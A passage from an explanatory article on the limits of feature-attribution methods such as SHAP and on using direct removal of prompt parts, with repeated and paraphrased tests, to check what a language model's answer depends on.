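- The feature varies continuously around the value in question. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof also extends to features with more than a few distinct values.
- The baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include simple functions made of straight-line pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size do.

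Suppose a user tries to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near *x* from the scores alone. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the first is present. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so the scores aren't guaranteed to do better than guessing. Increasing a feature with a positive score may not increase the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect the output.

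This is a worst-case result, so SHAP may still work well for a particular model. In experiments on eight datasets, however, SHAP and integrated gradients almost always performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to removing parts of a prompt, because a part has only two values, present and absent. Leave-one-out also isn't complete, as the all-zero scores for the footbridge show. Shapley values for parts of a prompt are complete and linear, and they have a weakness similar to the one the theorem describes. They can be the same for copies of a fact as for facts that work only together, so they don't show whether deleting one part would change the answer.

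Deleting the part and running the model does show that. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend specifying the question and then querying the model directly. They show how well this can work when a model's output can't change faster than some rate *L*. To find out whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by ε, the tester tries *n* random values. The test never reports an effect for a feature that has none, and it detects a real one with a probability of at least

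$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five tries give a probability of 92%. Ten features that vary together need about 20,000 tries.

Text has no comparable limit on how fast the output can change, since adding the word "not" can reverse an answer. Direct removal therefore avoids the impossibility result for a specific question, such as whether deleting this sentence changes this answer, but it can't guarantee that no other edit would change it.

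### Beyond the tested prompt

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call their method local because it analyses the steps of one particular piece of reasoning. Removal results are local in the same sense, and each broader claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The answer depends on this sentence in this prompt. | repeated runs with and without the sentence |
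| It does so however the user words the question. | the same removal with many paraphrases |
| It does so whatever else is in the context. | the same removal with different surrounding documents |
| The model depends on sentences like this for questions of this type. | removals across many separately chosen questions |
| A later version of the model behaves the same way. | the same tests on that version |

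The paraphrases should resemble what users write. If removing a sentence changes the answer for all 30 randomly chosen paraphrases, the effect could still be absent for up to about 10% of such paraphrases, at 95% confidence. Paraphrases that a language model generates may be more alike than those real users write, which would make the result look more general than it is.

A claim about a type of question needs evidence from different questions of that type, because 100 runs of one question are evidence about only that question. Zhai and colleagues therefore treat each maths problem, rather than each solution, as the unit when they calculate their margins of error. The questions also need to come from the range that the claim covers. A test on short warranty leaflets wouldn't justify a claim about long contracts, where more surrounding text could affect the answer.

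The evidence on whether results carry over to other models is mixed. Chowdhury and Manocha found that a set of reasoning steps sufficient for one model preserved the answer in models from other families 85% of the time, while Carter and colleagues found the opposite in their beer-review networks. Chowdhury and Manocha's result doesn't show that the models use the steps in the same way, because steps that contain the decisive calculation could lead almost any model to the answer.

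Closely related models may be more alike. Zhai and colleagues ranked seven areas of maths by how much of the reasoning was redundant. DeepSeek-R1's ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with that of a smaller model trained on its output, but only 0.07 with Qwen3's. Seven areas are too few for precise correlations. Even a modest update can change what a model has learned, and therefore which passages it needs, so testers who rely on a removal result should save the prompts and settings and repeat the most important removals whenever the model changes.
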